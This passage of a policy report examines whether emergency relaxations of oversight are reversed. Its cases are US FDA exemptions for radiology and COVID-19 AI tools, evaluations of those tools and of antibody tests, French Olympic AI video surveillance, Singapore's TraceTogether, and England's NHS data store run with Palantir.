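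This could happen without any malfunction. According to its fact sheet, CLEWICU gives no warning for nearly half of the patients who need a breathing tube. A nurse would have little reason to report a missed warning if the program was working as described.

Some of the flaws in the proposal were mistakes. HHS matched some product codes to the wrong devices, which left it unclear in places what it meant to exempt. HHS also included the unclassified device under a law that covers only class II. The FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted or notified it, although the law requires the health secretary to act through the head of the FDA. Staff at the FDA's device centre were among those who pointed out the problems.

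The notice's proposed exemptions never took effect, so HHS could withdraw them without restoring any requirements or disrupting anyone. The glove exemptions had applied from the day of publication, so HHS and the FDA had to begin reversing them in a separate notice. If HHS had exempted radiology AI in the same way, companies could have put new programs on sale in the three months before the reversal, and someone would then have had to decide what to do about those programs.

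### Harrison.ai's petition

The next attempt to exempt radiology AI was unrelated to any emergency. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes such software, petitioned the FDA to exempt six product codes from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The codes cover software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease and software that identifies urgent scans. HHS had included all six in its January 2021 proposal.

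Under the terms in FDA (2025), a company would qualify only if it already had a clearance for a related product. It would have to train users, disclose information about the software and monitor its performance after release. The existing technical requirements for each type of software and the rules on manufacturing quality would still apply. A company with a cleared program for detecting breast cancer, for example, could have released one for lung cancer without another review.

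Harrison.ai based its case on unmet need. Its statement, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The company blames regulation for the gap with Europe and Asia.

There is also a good general argument for monitoring after release. A review before sale relies on tests with a limited set of scans, and a program may do worse in a hospital with different scanners or patients. Only monitoring in use can reveal this. Harrison.ai's proposal would have required more monitoring than the FDA required for ELEFT or CLEWICU.

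Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, a large society of radiologists, accepted that the company had identified real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. If the agency had not answered within 180 days, the law would have treated the petition as granted, and the software would have been exempt. That deadline would have been April 20 if the FDA received the petition on October 22, the day it was submitted.

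The FDA's main reason was that one clearance does not show that a company will test its next product properly. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked at several years of successful applications under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every one on hold at some point, for reasons that included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software.

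This figure is better evidence than anything HHS offered in 2021, because it concerns what review finds. But a hold may mean only that the FDA asked for a clearer explanation, and all of these products eventually passed. The figure would be more persuasive if the agency had also said how many companies had to change their software, or how many applications failed.

The FDA also doubted that monitoring would catch what review had missed. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less accurate, since they see the images themselves. The agency replied that the correct answer is often unknown at the time. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist may need a biopsy to tell whether it is cancer. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring among the reasons for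 the refusal.

This objection applies most strongly to monitoring that relies on radiologists' impressions. A hospital could instead compare the program's results with later biopsies and cancer registries, which would reveal missed cancers, though perhaps only after a year or two. Harrison.ai's plan might have included such checks. But each company would have judged its own product's risk and decided how much monitoring was needed, and the petition included no way for the FDA to assess these plans, so a careless company could have done very little.

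The FDA suggested a narrower route to faster updates, the predetermined change control plan. In this plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of an ordinary review, the company can make those changes without applying again. Radiology AI was also reaching the market through ordinary review, and the FDA cleared at least 255 such devices in 2025.

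Two failed attempts are weak evidence that a third will fail. If each had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. The 2021 proposal was also unusually easy to defeat, because HHS had bypassed the FDA, made basic errors and published it days before a change of government. The FDA's 2026 rejection of Harrison.ai's proposal is stronger evidence, because that proposal was more careful and the FDA rejected it under a president who generally opposes strict regulation of AI.

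Both attempts were also public, and HHS or the FDA had to invite comments before exempting any of this software. Other relaxations can get much less attention, as the FDA's permanent policy on remote monitoring devices did.

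## How well the emergency deployments worked

Adverse event reports reveal little about how often a program is right, so measuring that requires testing the program. RAND, an American research institute, made the broadest search for such tests. In *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19*, Mann, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) listed the AI tools that clinicians or patients had used during the pandemic and looked for public evaluations of each one.

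### AI tools used in COVID-19 care

The team searched medical databases, news archives and FDA documents in December 2021. They counted a tool only if they found a record of its use in patient care, not just an announcement or FDA permission. (They made an exception for tools that anyone could open, such as symptom checkers on government websites.) They found 66 tools. Twenty read X-rays or CT scans of the lungs, 12 were symptom checkers, and 9 monitored patients for signs that they were getting worse. The rest had uses ranging from reading antigen test strips to ranking patients for lung transplants. Of the 64 tools with a known start date, 43 were in use by the end of June 2020.

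Mann and colleagues found 90 evaluations covering 42 of the tools. They found no public evaluations of the other 24, including nine of the symptom checkers and six of the deterioration tools. The lack of evaluations for deterioration tools is more worrying, because staff use them to decide which patients need more intensive care.

| Who wrote the evaluation | Evaluations | Favourable | Neutral or unfavourable |
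|---|---|---|---|
| People affiliated with the developer | 60 | 59 (98%) | 1 |
| Independent researchers | 30 | 14 (47%) | 16 (7 neutral, 9 unfavourable) |

The developers' figures may still be accurate despite this difference. Developers may not publish bad results, and independent researchers may prefer to test tools they already doubt. It would be fairer to compare developer and independent studies of the same tool. Still, a hospital that read only the developers' studies would have found almost no reason to reject any of the tools.

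Most of the evaluations, 73 of the 90, measured whether a tool's output was accurate. Eighteen of these gathered new data during the test, while 11 reused the data on which the developer had built the tool, which tends to make the tool look more accurate than it is. Only one evaluation measured an effect on patients' health. It compared death rates before and after the introduction of a tool, a weak design in a pandemic because treatments and the virus were also changing. Mann and colleagues found no randomized trial of any tool's effect on health.

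Many of the tools on the list did not depend on relaxed rules. Four had emergency use authorizations, and 12 had passed ordinary FDA review. Seventeen were in use before the pandemic and went into COVID-19 care unchanged, and developers adapted another 17 from earlier products. Many were used only outside the United States. At least one tool, which checks breathing tube placement on chest X-rays, did depend on a relaxation. Its developer released it under FDA guidance that let companies skip review.

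Mann and colleagues did not judge the quality of the evaluations, so some of the 39 tools with at least one favourable study may have poor evidence behind them. Only ten had support from an independent, peer-reviewed study. But hospitals may have tested tools without publishing the results, and a tool without a published evaluation could still work well.

### Models that researchers published

Two other reviews reached harsher conclusions, but they assessed models described in research papers, whether or not any hospital used them. Most of the 66 tools on RAND's list had not appeared in earlier reviews, so a failure rate for published models is weak evidence of how well the tools in use worked.

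Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, several times as new papers appeared. By spring 2020 they had assessed 66 models and recommended none. The final version, from 2022, covers 606 models, or tests of models, that predict who will catch COVID-19 or how ill patients will become. It rates 545 of them (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that the models probably perform worse in practice than their papers suggest.

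The most common fault was too little data. Half the models were built on data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only 74 patients had the outcome the model was supposed to predict. With so few cases, a model can learn coincidences in the sample. If six of the patients who died happened to arrive on a Tuesday, a flexible enough model may treat a Tuesday arrival as a sign of higher risk. Other researchers handled missing data badly, and 96 of the models were not validated.

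Haste explains only part of this. In a quarter of the cases, Wynants and colleagues found fault only with the statistical analysis, which the researchers could have improved without collecting more patient data. Sound work was also possible in the time available. QCovid, a group of British models that estimate a person's risk of being hospitalised with or dying from COVID-19, was among the seven new models at low risk of bias.

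*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. It began with 2,212 studies, excluded those that were irrelevant or too poorly documented, and examined the remaining 61 in detail (62 in the version published in 2021). It concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Forty-seven of the 61 papers tested a model only on data from the same source as its training data, and one team tested its model on scans it had already used for training.

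Some teams also took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their healthy scans from children. A model can then score very well by telling adults from children, but fail in a hospital where every patient is an adult. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* attributes most of the apparent accuracy of typical X-ray models to shortcuts like this. It also warns that another hospital's data can contain the same shortcuts, so a model may pass an outside test for the wrong reason.

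Both reviews assessed the studies' methods, so a model rated at high risk of bias may still work, but its paper offers a hospital little evidence that it does.

### Tests of Epic's deterioration index

Researchers have repeatedly tested the Deterioration Index, which uses the records of patients on ordinary wards to predict whether they will die or need intensive care. Hundreds of hospitals use the program, which is made by Epic Systems, whose electronic records software had about 41% of the American inpatient market in 2025. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) noted in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* that the index had not gone through formal FDA vetting, although the agency regards such software as a medical device. Hospitals were already using it before the pandemic, so its introduction did not depend on an emergency relaxation.

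The usual measure of such a program is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did not. A perfect program has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies with about 543,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own earlier tests.

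Results for COVID-19 patients varied more, and a hospital could not have known in advance which result it would get. Two studies at the University of Michigan, with 607 and 392 patients, found AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79. A third, with 500 patients, found 0.63. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports that another index, MCURES, scored 0.80 on the same task.

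Hospitals also need to know whether something simpler would match the AUROC of 0.79. Edelson and colleagues compared six warning scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out on paper from routine observations.

| Score | Type | FDA clearance by 2024 | AUROC | High scores followed within 24 hours by death or intensive care |
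|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | Yes | 0.895 | 23.3% |
| NEWS | Paper score | Not listed as cleared | 0.829 | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | AI | Yes | 0.828 | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | No | 0.808 | 14.5% |

At the high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS. At least one member of the team is affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART, so eCART's lead needs independent confirmation. AgileMD also competes with Epic, but it gains nothing from a good result for NEWS, which is a free paper score.

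Average results can also hide problems that matter on a ward. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested Epic's index on 13,737 patients. Its individual predictions were acceptable, but it was poor at distinguishing patients who deteriorated during their stay from those who did not. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

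Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell further short of the company's figures. Patel and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. In one of the tests, the program caught only a third of the patients with sepsis.

Even an accurate warning helps only if staff notice it, act on it and can do something useful in response. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a systematic review that found only one trial randomizing individual patients to care with or without an early warning score. In that trial, the score did not significantly change how many patients went to intensive care.

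### Antibody tests sold without review

The clearest evidence of what can happen when a regulator drops a check comes from antibody (serology) tests, which look for signs of a past infection in the blood. On March 16, 2020, the FDA let companies sell these tests for COVID-19 without an EUA if they had validated them and included a warning that the FDA had not reviewed them. According to CNN, the agency reasoned that researchers needed the tests to find out how far the virus had spread.

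Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had responded by telling the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April the number had reached 164, according to Fierce Biotech. In *The Role of Antibody Testing for SARS-CoV-2*, laboratory specialists Theel, Slev and colleagues (2020) called the absence of FDA oversight concerning.

The National Cancer Institute, a federal research body, began independently evaluating COVID-19 antibody test kits, and the FDA had its results for 13 of them by early May. *COVID-19 Serological Tests* (Ghaffari, Meurant and Ardakani, 2020) reviewed independent studies of tests on the market and found that accuracy varied widely and often differed from what manufacturers claimed.

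Like the screening armband, even a fairly good antibody test would produce many false positives while few people had caught the virus. Some people who received a false positive might then stop taking precautions because they believed they had already had COVID-19.

On May 4, seven weeks after relaxing the rule, the FDA tightened it again. According to the CDC notice *FDA Updates Policy about Serology Tests for COVID-19* (2020), manufacturers had ten business days to request an EUA and submit their data, counted from the new policy or from the day they notified the FDA of their test, whichever was later. The FDA also published accuracy thresholds, and RAPS reported that it threatened to name companies that did not comply. The FDA said the balance of risks and benefits had changed since mid-March, partly because it now had the cancer institute's data.

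By August, 40 commercial antibody tests had an emergency use authorization, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*. That same month, HHS announced that laboratories did not need the FDA's permission for tests they developed themselves, a policy it reversed in November 2021.

Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the two officials responsible for reviewing tests, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy "was flawed", according to MD+DI. They thought other factors might have contributed, and MedTech Dive reports that one was government officials promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. But they accepted that their policy had let unauthorized products flood the market, and concluded that the FDA should authorize tests before companies sell them. Their conclusion carries more weight because they were criticising their own decision, although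 people who run a review office can be expected to favour review.

### How much normal clearance tells a hospital

The evidence behind emergency AI tools was poor, but normal review usually doesn't produce much better evidence on patients' health, which weakens the argument for restoring it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

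| AI devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication of a trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the trials measured how accurately the device made a diagnosis, rather than patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness and quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

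The true number of devices with such evidence is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would have missed unregistered studies and trials that a summary did not mention. But Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different method and got a similar result. They read the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Six summaries reported a randomized trial, three reported patient outcomes, and nearly half did not state what kind of study the company had done.

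Evidence of better health is rare under both emergency and ordinary oversight. RAND found one mortality study among 66 emergency tools, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found three devices among 1,357. These figures don't show that emergency tools were better tested, because RAND's team accepted almost any public document, while Abulibdeh and colleagues counted registered trials.

Proof of benefit to patients may be too much to ask of a device. Nobody expects a manufacturer to prove that a new thermometer saves lives, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI with other devices. If a program finds tumours that doctors know how to treat, good evidence of accuracy may be enough. The argument is weaker for deterioration warnings, because more has to happen between the prediction and any benefit to the patient.

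Normal review checks accuracy, and the FDA's holds on radiology software suggest that companies sometimes get their performance tests wrong. The antibody episode suggests that bad products reach the market quickly when nobody checks. But clearance was not a reliable sign of the better warning scores at Yale. Of the two cleared AI scores, eCART came first and the Rothman Index did no better than the paper score.

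Restoring the rule is therefore useful mainly for filtering out products that do not do what their makers claim. It does not establish whether a hospital's patients will be better off, and neither does 510(k) review of products already deployed. If a deterioration program passes that review, regulators have shown only that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier program, which may never have helped patients either.

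### What delay costs

Checks also do harm when they keep useful products from patients, and the best evidence again comes from tests. In early 2020 the FDA would not let laboratories use their own tests for the virus without an EUA, and relied on a CDC test that turned out to be faulty. FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version)* (2022) argues that no alternative was ready because the agency had discouraged laboratories from developing one. In the blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, the same critics say that people had predicted the problem years earlier. These critics are lawyers who advise test makers, but the FDA's own actions support them. After the CDC's difficulties, the agency made it easier for laboratories and companies to offer tests, and RAPS later reported a total of 243 authorized tests.

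Slow approval of home tests may have done even more harm. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that making rapid home tests available from June to the end of 2020 would have averted 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to the American economy. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would have tested themselves and then stayed at home. But even a tenth of that benefit would be large compared with the harm from some inaccurate tests.

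Antibody tests were much less helpful than virus tests. People who tested positive for the virus could isolate that day, but most people could do nothing useful with a positive antibody result. Researchers did need antibody tests to measure the spread of the virus, but a few accurate tests would have been better for this than 164 tests of doubtful accuracy.

Most of the claimed benefits of AI tools remain unmeasured. Developers said their products would speed up care or save staff time, and RAND's team found six studies of the time needed to evaluate patients. The case for using the tools was probably strongest where virus tests had run out. Five of the lung-scan tools were meant to stand in for unavailable tests, and three tools in China were used more than 100,000 times each. A doctor with many patients waiting and no swabs may reasonably use a program of uncertain accuracy, but that reason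 disappears once swabs are plentiful. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from their final update because testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020.

Whether early access is worth its risks also depends on how long bad products stay in use. Suppose a tool works with probability p, doing b units of good each month if it works and h units of harm if it doesn't. A full review would take d months and always give the right answer. Compared with making patients wait for the review, releasing the tool at once does, on average, pbd more units of good and (1 − p)h(d + D) more units of harm, where D is the number of months a bad tool stays in use after the review would have finished.

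Let p be 0.5, b be 3, h be 1 and d be 6 months. Early release then gains 9 units. If hospitals drop a bad tool as soon as the review would have ended, the expected harm is 3, so early release is better. If they keep it for another two years, the harm is 15, and waiting would have been better. The two options break even at 12 extra months. Real reviews make mistakes and harms vary from month to month, but early release still makes more sense when bad products are more reliably removed later.

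Products can also be tested while in use. *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* describes how the FDA sent makers of authorized virus tests the same panel of samples so it could compare the smallest amount of virus each test could detect. Taking part was a condition of authorization. RAPS reported that, after the antibody episode, Shuren and Stenzel proposed that the government or a body it appoints prepare before the next outbreak to evaluate tests. A similar body could keep a private collection of scans from many hospitals and run each new program on them within days. It would have to choose the scans carefully, because shared shortcuts could let a bad program pass.

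### Whether poor results led to withdrawal

The FDA did take antibody tests off the market after poor results. By the time Shuren and Stenzel wrote their article, it had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and flagged 88 foreign companies for import checks, according to Quartz. Most of the 225 tests cannot have lost EUAs, contrary to Quartz's description, because the agency had issued only 40 to commercial antibody tests by August 2020. The FDA had also removed poor respirators from its list within weeks of federal tests.

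There is no known comparable withdrawal of an AI tool for poor predictions during the pandemic. The four products with EUAs stayed on the FDA's list, and Epic's index remained in wide use after independent researchers showed that a paper score could do better. Some tools probably fell out of use for other reasons. One program on RAND's list predicted which patients would respond to hydroxychloroquine, and it had no use after trials showed that the drug did not work against COVID-19.

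The normal system for correcting faulty devices also seems better at catching malfunctions than inaccurate predictions. Lin and colleagues found that 40 of the 691 cleared AI devices had been recalled, with 113 recalls in total. Three-quarters of the recalls involved software problems, such as flipped images, lost scans and wrong drug doses. Very few of the recalls concerned a program that ran as intended but was not accurate enough.

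Antibody tests were easier to judge than deterioration programs. A laboratory can collect blood from people known to have had the virus, run every kit on the same samples and get results that apply almost anywhere. The FDA could then act against a specific company. A deterioration program may do well in one hospital and badly in another, and its results depend partly on how staff respond. Epic's index also had no authorization for the FDA to revoke, so each hospital had to decide whether to stop using it, and few hospitals have the staff to repeat the Yale researchers' analysis of 362,926 patient stays.

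## Surveillance and data systems introduced for emergencies and exceptional events

Governments that introduce surveillance or data systems for an emergency usually promise to limit them. France set an end date for AI analysis of video at the 2024 Olympics. Singapore promised to use its contact tracing data only to trace contacts. England's health service promised to close its COVID-19 data store after the pandemic. Of the three, only Singapore has shut its system down, and it first had to qualify its promise.

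### France: AI video analysis for the Paris Olympics

France had known since 2017 that it would host the Paris Olympics, so legislators were planning for an exceptional event rather than reacting to a sudden crisis. The case is therefore evidence about how temporary permissions end, but not about how governments decide under emergency pressure. The permission should also have been easy to end, because the Games finished on a known date.

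French law normally lets cities film public spaces but not run software that systematically analyses the footage. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on this basis in *Nice* against the city's use of algorithms on cameras at school entrances. Software companies had been selling such systems for years while their legality was in doubt.

Article 10 of a French law of May 19, 2023 created an exception, valid until March 31, 2025, that allowed police and transport operators to use AI on live video to protect large sporting, recreational or cultural events. The software looked for eight kinds of incident, such as a fire or an abandoned bag, and alerted a human operator, who decided what to do. The law banned facial recognition. The government gave the threat of terrorism and the volume of video as reasons for the exception. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000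 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

Four organisations took part. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used software from Wintics. The city of Cannes used a rival product from Videtics, first at its film festival and later at events such as its Christmas market. The law also required an evaluation by a committee that included members of parliament.

### How accurate the video software was

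The Comité d'évaluation published its findings in January 2025, two months before the exception expired. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), found that the software's accuracy depended heavily on what it was used to detect.

| What the software looked for | Committee's view of its accuracy | False alerts, where counted |
|---|---|---|
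| People or vehicles in a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | RATP 324 of 1,546 (21%); SNCF 233 of 893 (26%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Paris police 0 of 21 |
| Crowds that are too dense | Generally satisfactory | RATP 41 of 346 (12%); Paris police 42 of 401 (10%) |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | Paris police 0 of 2 |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP 151 of 193 (78%); SNCF 423 of 629 (67%) |
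| Firearms | Uneven | Tested only in Cannes |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police 3 of 7 |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police dropped it before the Games |

The RATP figures come from the Olympics, the police figures from the Paralympics and the SNCF figures from six events. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet used to the software.

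The software mistook illuminated signs and sunset reflections for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a kerb for a person lying on the ground. At the film festival it reported a gun when somebody scratched their nose, but missed some of the weapons police officers were carrying. More seriously, it classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

Correct alerts were often useless too. During the Olympics, 102 of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. RATP received 2,085 alerts for the three types of incident in the table. Of these, 1,569 were technically correct, but RATP judged only 14 relevant to its work, or about one in 150 of all the alerts. In Cannes, the software raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them and never needed to send anyone out.

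The Paris police found the software more useful, reporting that 55 of their 431 detections at the Paralympics led the control room to act. Cannes also reported better results at later events, after choosing more suitable cameras and raising the alarm threshold. The committee concluded that the software had limited but real practical value, and was most useful for detecting intrusions and people moving the wrong way.

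These figures cover the alerts and give almost no information about the incidents the software missed. Someone has to watch the same video to find those. The committee repeatedly asked operators to do this for a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. Several operators had also set the alert thresholds high to avoid disturbing staff. RATP set a very high threshold for crowd movements and received no alerts of that kind during the Olympics, either because nothing happened or because the software would not have reported it.

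The committee found that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties. It declined to recommend whether to end the exception, extend it or make it permanent, because it regarded this as a political choice.

### How the French trial ended and came back

Legislators started to extend the trial before it expired. On February 6, 2025, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, considered a bill on transport security. Pauget (2025), in *Amendement no 211 (Rect)*, proposed moving the trial's end date from March 31, 2025 to December 31, 2027, and the amendment passed.

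A Sénat review that month gave the main argument for an extension. The upper house's reviewers thought the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They noted that all four users had praised the technology and that the evaluation committee had found no harm to civil liberties. They thought more time would help because operators had rushed to install the software before the Games, and it worked better once they had adjusted it to each camera.

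Inconclusive results are a reasonable argument for extending a trial once. But a trial that does not measure what the software misses will be inconclusive however long it lasts, and if inconclusive results justify an extension, the operators lose nothing by not measuring. A better extension would have allowed further use only if the operators did the sampling that the committee wanted.

The exception expired on March 31 because the transport bill was not yet law. On April 24, the Constitutional Council, which reviews bills before they take effect, struck out the extension. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question from Bouloux to the interior minister, records both events. The Council held that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original transport bill, according to a submission on a later bill by La Quadrature du Net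 (2025), a French digital rights group. The Council did not find that the surveillance was excessive. A majority of legislators had voted to keep the exception, but the rule returned because of how they had tried to extend it.

The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The Conseil d'État, which also advises the government on draft laws, complained that the bill's impact study included too little about how the exceptions from 2024 had worked. It also suggested changing the title to make clear that the bill made some of them permanent. The Assemblée nationale's rapporteur for the security measures pointed out that the extended video trial would end before the 2030 Games began, and thought this was appropriate because an experiment should not go on forever. In joint negotiations, recorded by the Sénat, the two houses kept the extension and added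 more ethical support for the staff involved.

That law took effect on March 20, 2026 and revived the trial until December 31, 2027, after France had gone almost a year without a legal basis for it. Anyone counting expired laws in the summer of 2025 would have recorded the trial's earlier authorization as a success for the sunset clause.

Parliament changed the new date after four months. A security bill known as RIPOST, which also dealt with illegal raves and dangerous driving, included an article that would extend the trial to the end of 2030. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale tried to delete the article, objecting that it also let authorities use the software at buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the green group, proposed keeping the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the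 software was effective. Parliament passed the extension in July. According to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026), the Constitutional Council struck out parts of the law before it came into force but left the video article in place.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls this a strategy of small steps. The original exception covered individual events, and permission usually lasted a few weeks. The new law lets officials authorise the software around an exposed building for up to three months and renew the authorisation for as long as the threat continues. The group expects such authorisations to become almost permanent in practice, and notes that officials have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. The group campaigns against the technology, but its reading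 of the renewal rule is hard to dispute, since a station or cathedral that is a likely target now will probably still be one in three months. The government's version of the article, published by the Assemblée nationale, required officials to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer held, but this safeguard depends on the same officials deciding that the threat has passed.

As of late 2026, the trial is therefore legal until 2030 and broader than the one that expired. It is still officially an experiment, but in May some senators introduced a bill to make the technology generally available (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, 2026). The Assemblée nationale has separately approved, at first reading, a trial of software that looks for shoplifting. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops already use such software,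 although the Conseil d'État and CNIL, the data protection authority, regard it as illegal.

### Singapore: TraceTogether

Singapore launched its contact tracing app, TraceTogether, on March 20, 2020, and later gave out small tokens that did the same job for people without a suitable phone. The app, which did not use AI, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby and kept the encrypted records on the phone for 25 days. Health officials could ask anyone who tested positive to upload the records, and could then warn the people that person had been near.

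Ministers promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, and the app's privacy statement included the same limit. The promise mattered because the system needed wide participation, and by the end of 2020 more than 70% of residents had joined. The government was also preparing to require the app or token for entry to shops, workplaces and other public venues.

On January 4, 2021, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the police could obtain data from TraceTogether, the country's contact-tracing app, for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to hand over data they need, and the app's data was not exempt. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the technology, admitted that he had not thought of the Code when he promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By then, the police had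 sought the data in one murder case.

The promise was therefore false from the start, though apparently through carelessness. A general police power already applied to any data the state could access, so nobody had to extend a power or pass a new law to break the promise.

The government responded within a month. In February 2021 Parliament passed a law restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The law also required the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once the system was no longer needed to control COVID-19. Critics would have preferred a complete ban on police use, which people had been promised when they joined. The government replied that the police should not have to ignore evidence that might solve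 a murder.

The law set no end date and left the decision to end the system to a minister. Singapore nevertheless stopped requiring check-ins at most venues in April 2022 and switched the system off in February 2023. The health ministry said it had deleted the identifiable contact tracing data, except the data in the murder case, and invited people to return their tokens for recycling. It kept registration details such as names and phone numbers so it could restart the system quickly in another emergency. There is no sign that it has restarted it.

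Singapore lost little by ending the system. By 2023 it had stopped tracing most contacts, so the data had little value to the health ministry, and the public was tired of carrying tokens. The dispute over police access had also led to a legal duty to delete the data. That duty might not exist if nobody had asked about police access in Parliament.

### England: the COVID-19 data store and Palantir

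In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England did not know from day to day how many free beds, ventilators or healthy staff its hospitals had. It built a COVID-19 data store to bring this information together, with help from several technology companies. The most controversial was Palantir, an American firm known for its work with intelligence agencies and the military. Palantir charged £1 for the first few months of its Foundry software, which combines data from many sources so that staff can search it and build planning tools.

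The NHS promised to close the data store and destroy or return the data when the outbreak was contained. This required three separate arrangements to end: the legal permission to share patient data, the contract with Palantir, and the use of the tools that staff had built.

The legal permission came from notices under the Control of Patient Information Regulations 2002, which let the health secretary require organisations to share confidential patient information during an outbreak. The first notices were due to expire on September 30, 2020. The health secretary extended them four times, and they lapsed on June 30, 2022, after a little over two years. Organisations that still wanted the data then needed another legal basis.

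After the cheap trial period and a short extension, the NHS signed a two-year deal with Palantir in December 2020, worth about £23 million, without an open competition. The news site openDemocracy, supported by the legal campaign group Foxglove, sued the government over the deal. The government settled in 2021 by agreeing to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond COVID-19. By then, the NHS was using Palantir's Foundry software to plan vaccinations, and it later used the software to reduce waiting lists for surgery.

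When the two years were up, the NHS extended the deal by six months for about £11.5 million. In June 2023 it paid Palantir about £25 million more to keep the tools running and prepare to move them to a permanent replacement, the Federated Data Platform. In November 2023 it awarded the contract for that platform, worth up to £330 million over up to seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. At the end of 2026 the contract has about four years left if the NHS uses the full term.

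The NHS has a good case for continuing to use the tools. Hospitals relied on them for vaccinations and then for a record backlog of operations, and closing them on the day the emergency notices lapsed would have sent managers back to spreadsheets. The NHS also says that it controls the data, and that Palantir may process it only on the NHS's instructions and may not sell it or use it for its own purposes. Most importantly, the NHS ran an open competition that Palantir could have lost, which is what critics of emergency contracts usually demand.

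Critics answer that the competition came three years too late. Palantir had spent that time learning how NHS data worked, training staff and building tools on its own software, and the NHS had paid it for most of that period. A rival had to offer enough to justify moving everything. The NHS also signed the £25 million transition deal with Palantir five months before it announced the winner. Campaigners have other objections to the platform, including Palantir's work for military and immigration agencies and the lack of a patient opt-out.

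Both sides can cite the award as evidence, since Palantir may have won because it had the best product, which is also a plausible reason for the NHS to have kept using it, or because it had a head start that no other company could match. Better evidence would be how the bids compared on the parts of the score that depended on experience with the existing system, or what the losing bidders say they would have needed to compete. A simpler precaution would have been to start the competition in 2020, when Palantir's advantage was still small.

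In England, the rule on patient data returned in June 2022, and the competition eventually gave the Palantir contract a form of normal procurement review. But in practice the NHS did not return to its earlier arrangements, because it moved the emergency tools to the new platform instead of closing them.

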